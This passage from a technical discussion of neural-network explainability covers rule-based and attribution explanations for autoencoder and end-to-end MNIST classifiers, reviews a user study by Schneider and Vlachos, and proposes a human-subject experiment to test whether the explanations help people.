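The hybrid explanation depends on a short rule at the top. A reader needs at most five pictures to see why a 3-of-5 rule fired, but would need about 45 for a majority vote over 90 units, which is too many to be useful. For the MNIST autoencoder, the search found no accurate rule of any length, so there is no reliable list of units to illustrate. If reconstruction moves the complexity from the hidden units to the last layer, simpler hidden units won't help anyone understand a decision.

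In Odense's preliminary test, the autoencoder's last layer was much more explainable when the rules used principal components instead of units. LIME needs only an output, so one could illustrate a component with weights $v_j$ by adding the output $\sigma(\sum_j v_j h_j - a)$ to the network. The pictures might not mean anything, though, because a component may mix several things that a person would keep apart.

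An ordinary attribution map for the predicted digit can still be computed, because it doesn't require a rule. It would show where the evidence for a 7 lies, but not how the network combines that evidence.

### Do the explanations help people?

Grid scores and correlations can't show whether an explanation helps anyone. Schneider and Vlachos (2022) tested theirs on people in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*. Their explanation of a decision shows the original image beside the two kinds of reconstruction they had compared on Fashion-MNIST, one from the classifier and one from an autoencoder. If a detail appears in the autoencoder's reconstruction but not in the classifier's, the classifier has discarded it. Schneider and Vlachos report that even non-experts could identify concepts relevant or irrelevant to the classifier.

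The autoencoder in that study is only a reference, so the study doesn't compare explanations of pretrained and end-to-end networks. The method would also show very little about a classifier built on a frozen autoencoder. The classifier's hidden layers are trained the same way as the reference autoencoder's, so the two reconstructions should look nearly the same. The classifier discards information mainly in its softmax layer, so seeing what was lost would require reconstructing the image from the ten class scores.

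Gairola and colleagues, Crabbé and van der Schaar, and Odense didn't test their explanations on users. In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues used human participants to compare training methods, but asked them about features rather than decisions.

In a direct test, participants would see an image, the network's answer and an explanation, then predict whether covering a given part of the image would change the answer. One group would see explanations of the autoencoder network, and a second group of equal size would see explanations of the end-to-end network. Both groups would get the same mix of changed and unchanged answers. Each network would also need a group that sees no explanation, because one network's answers may be easier to guess even without one.
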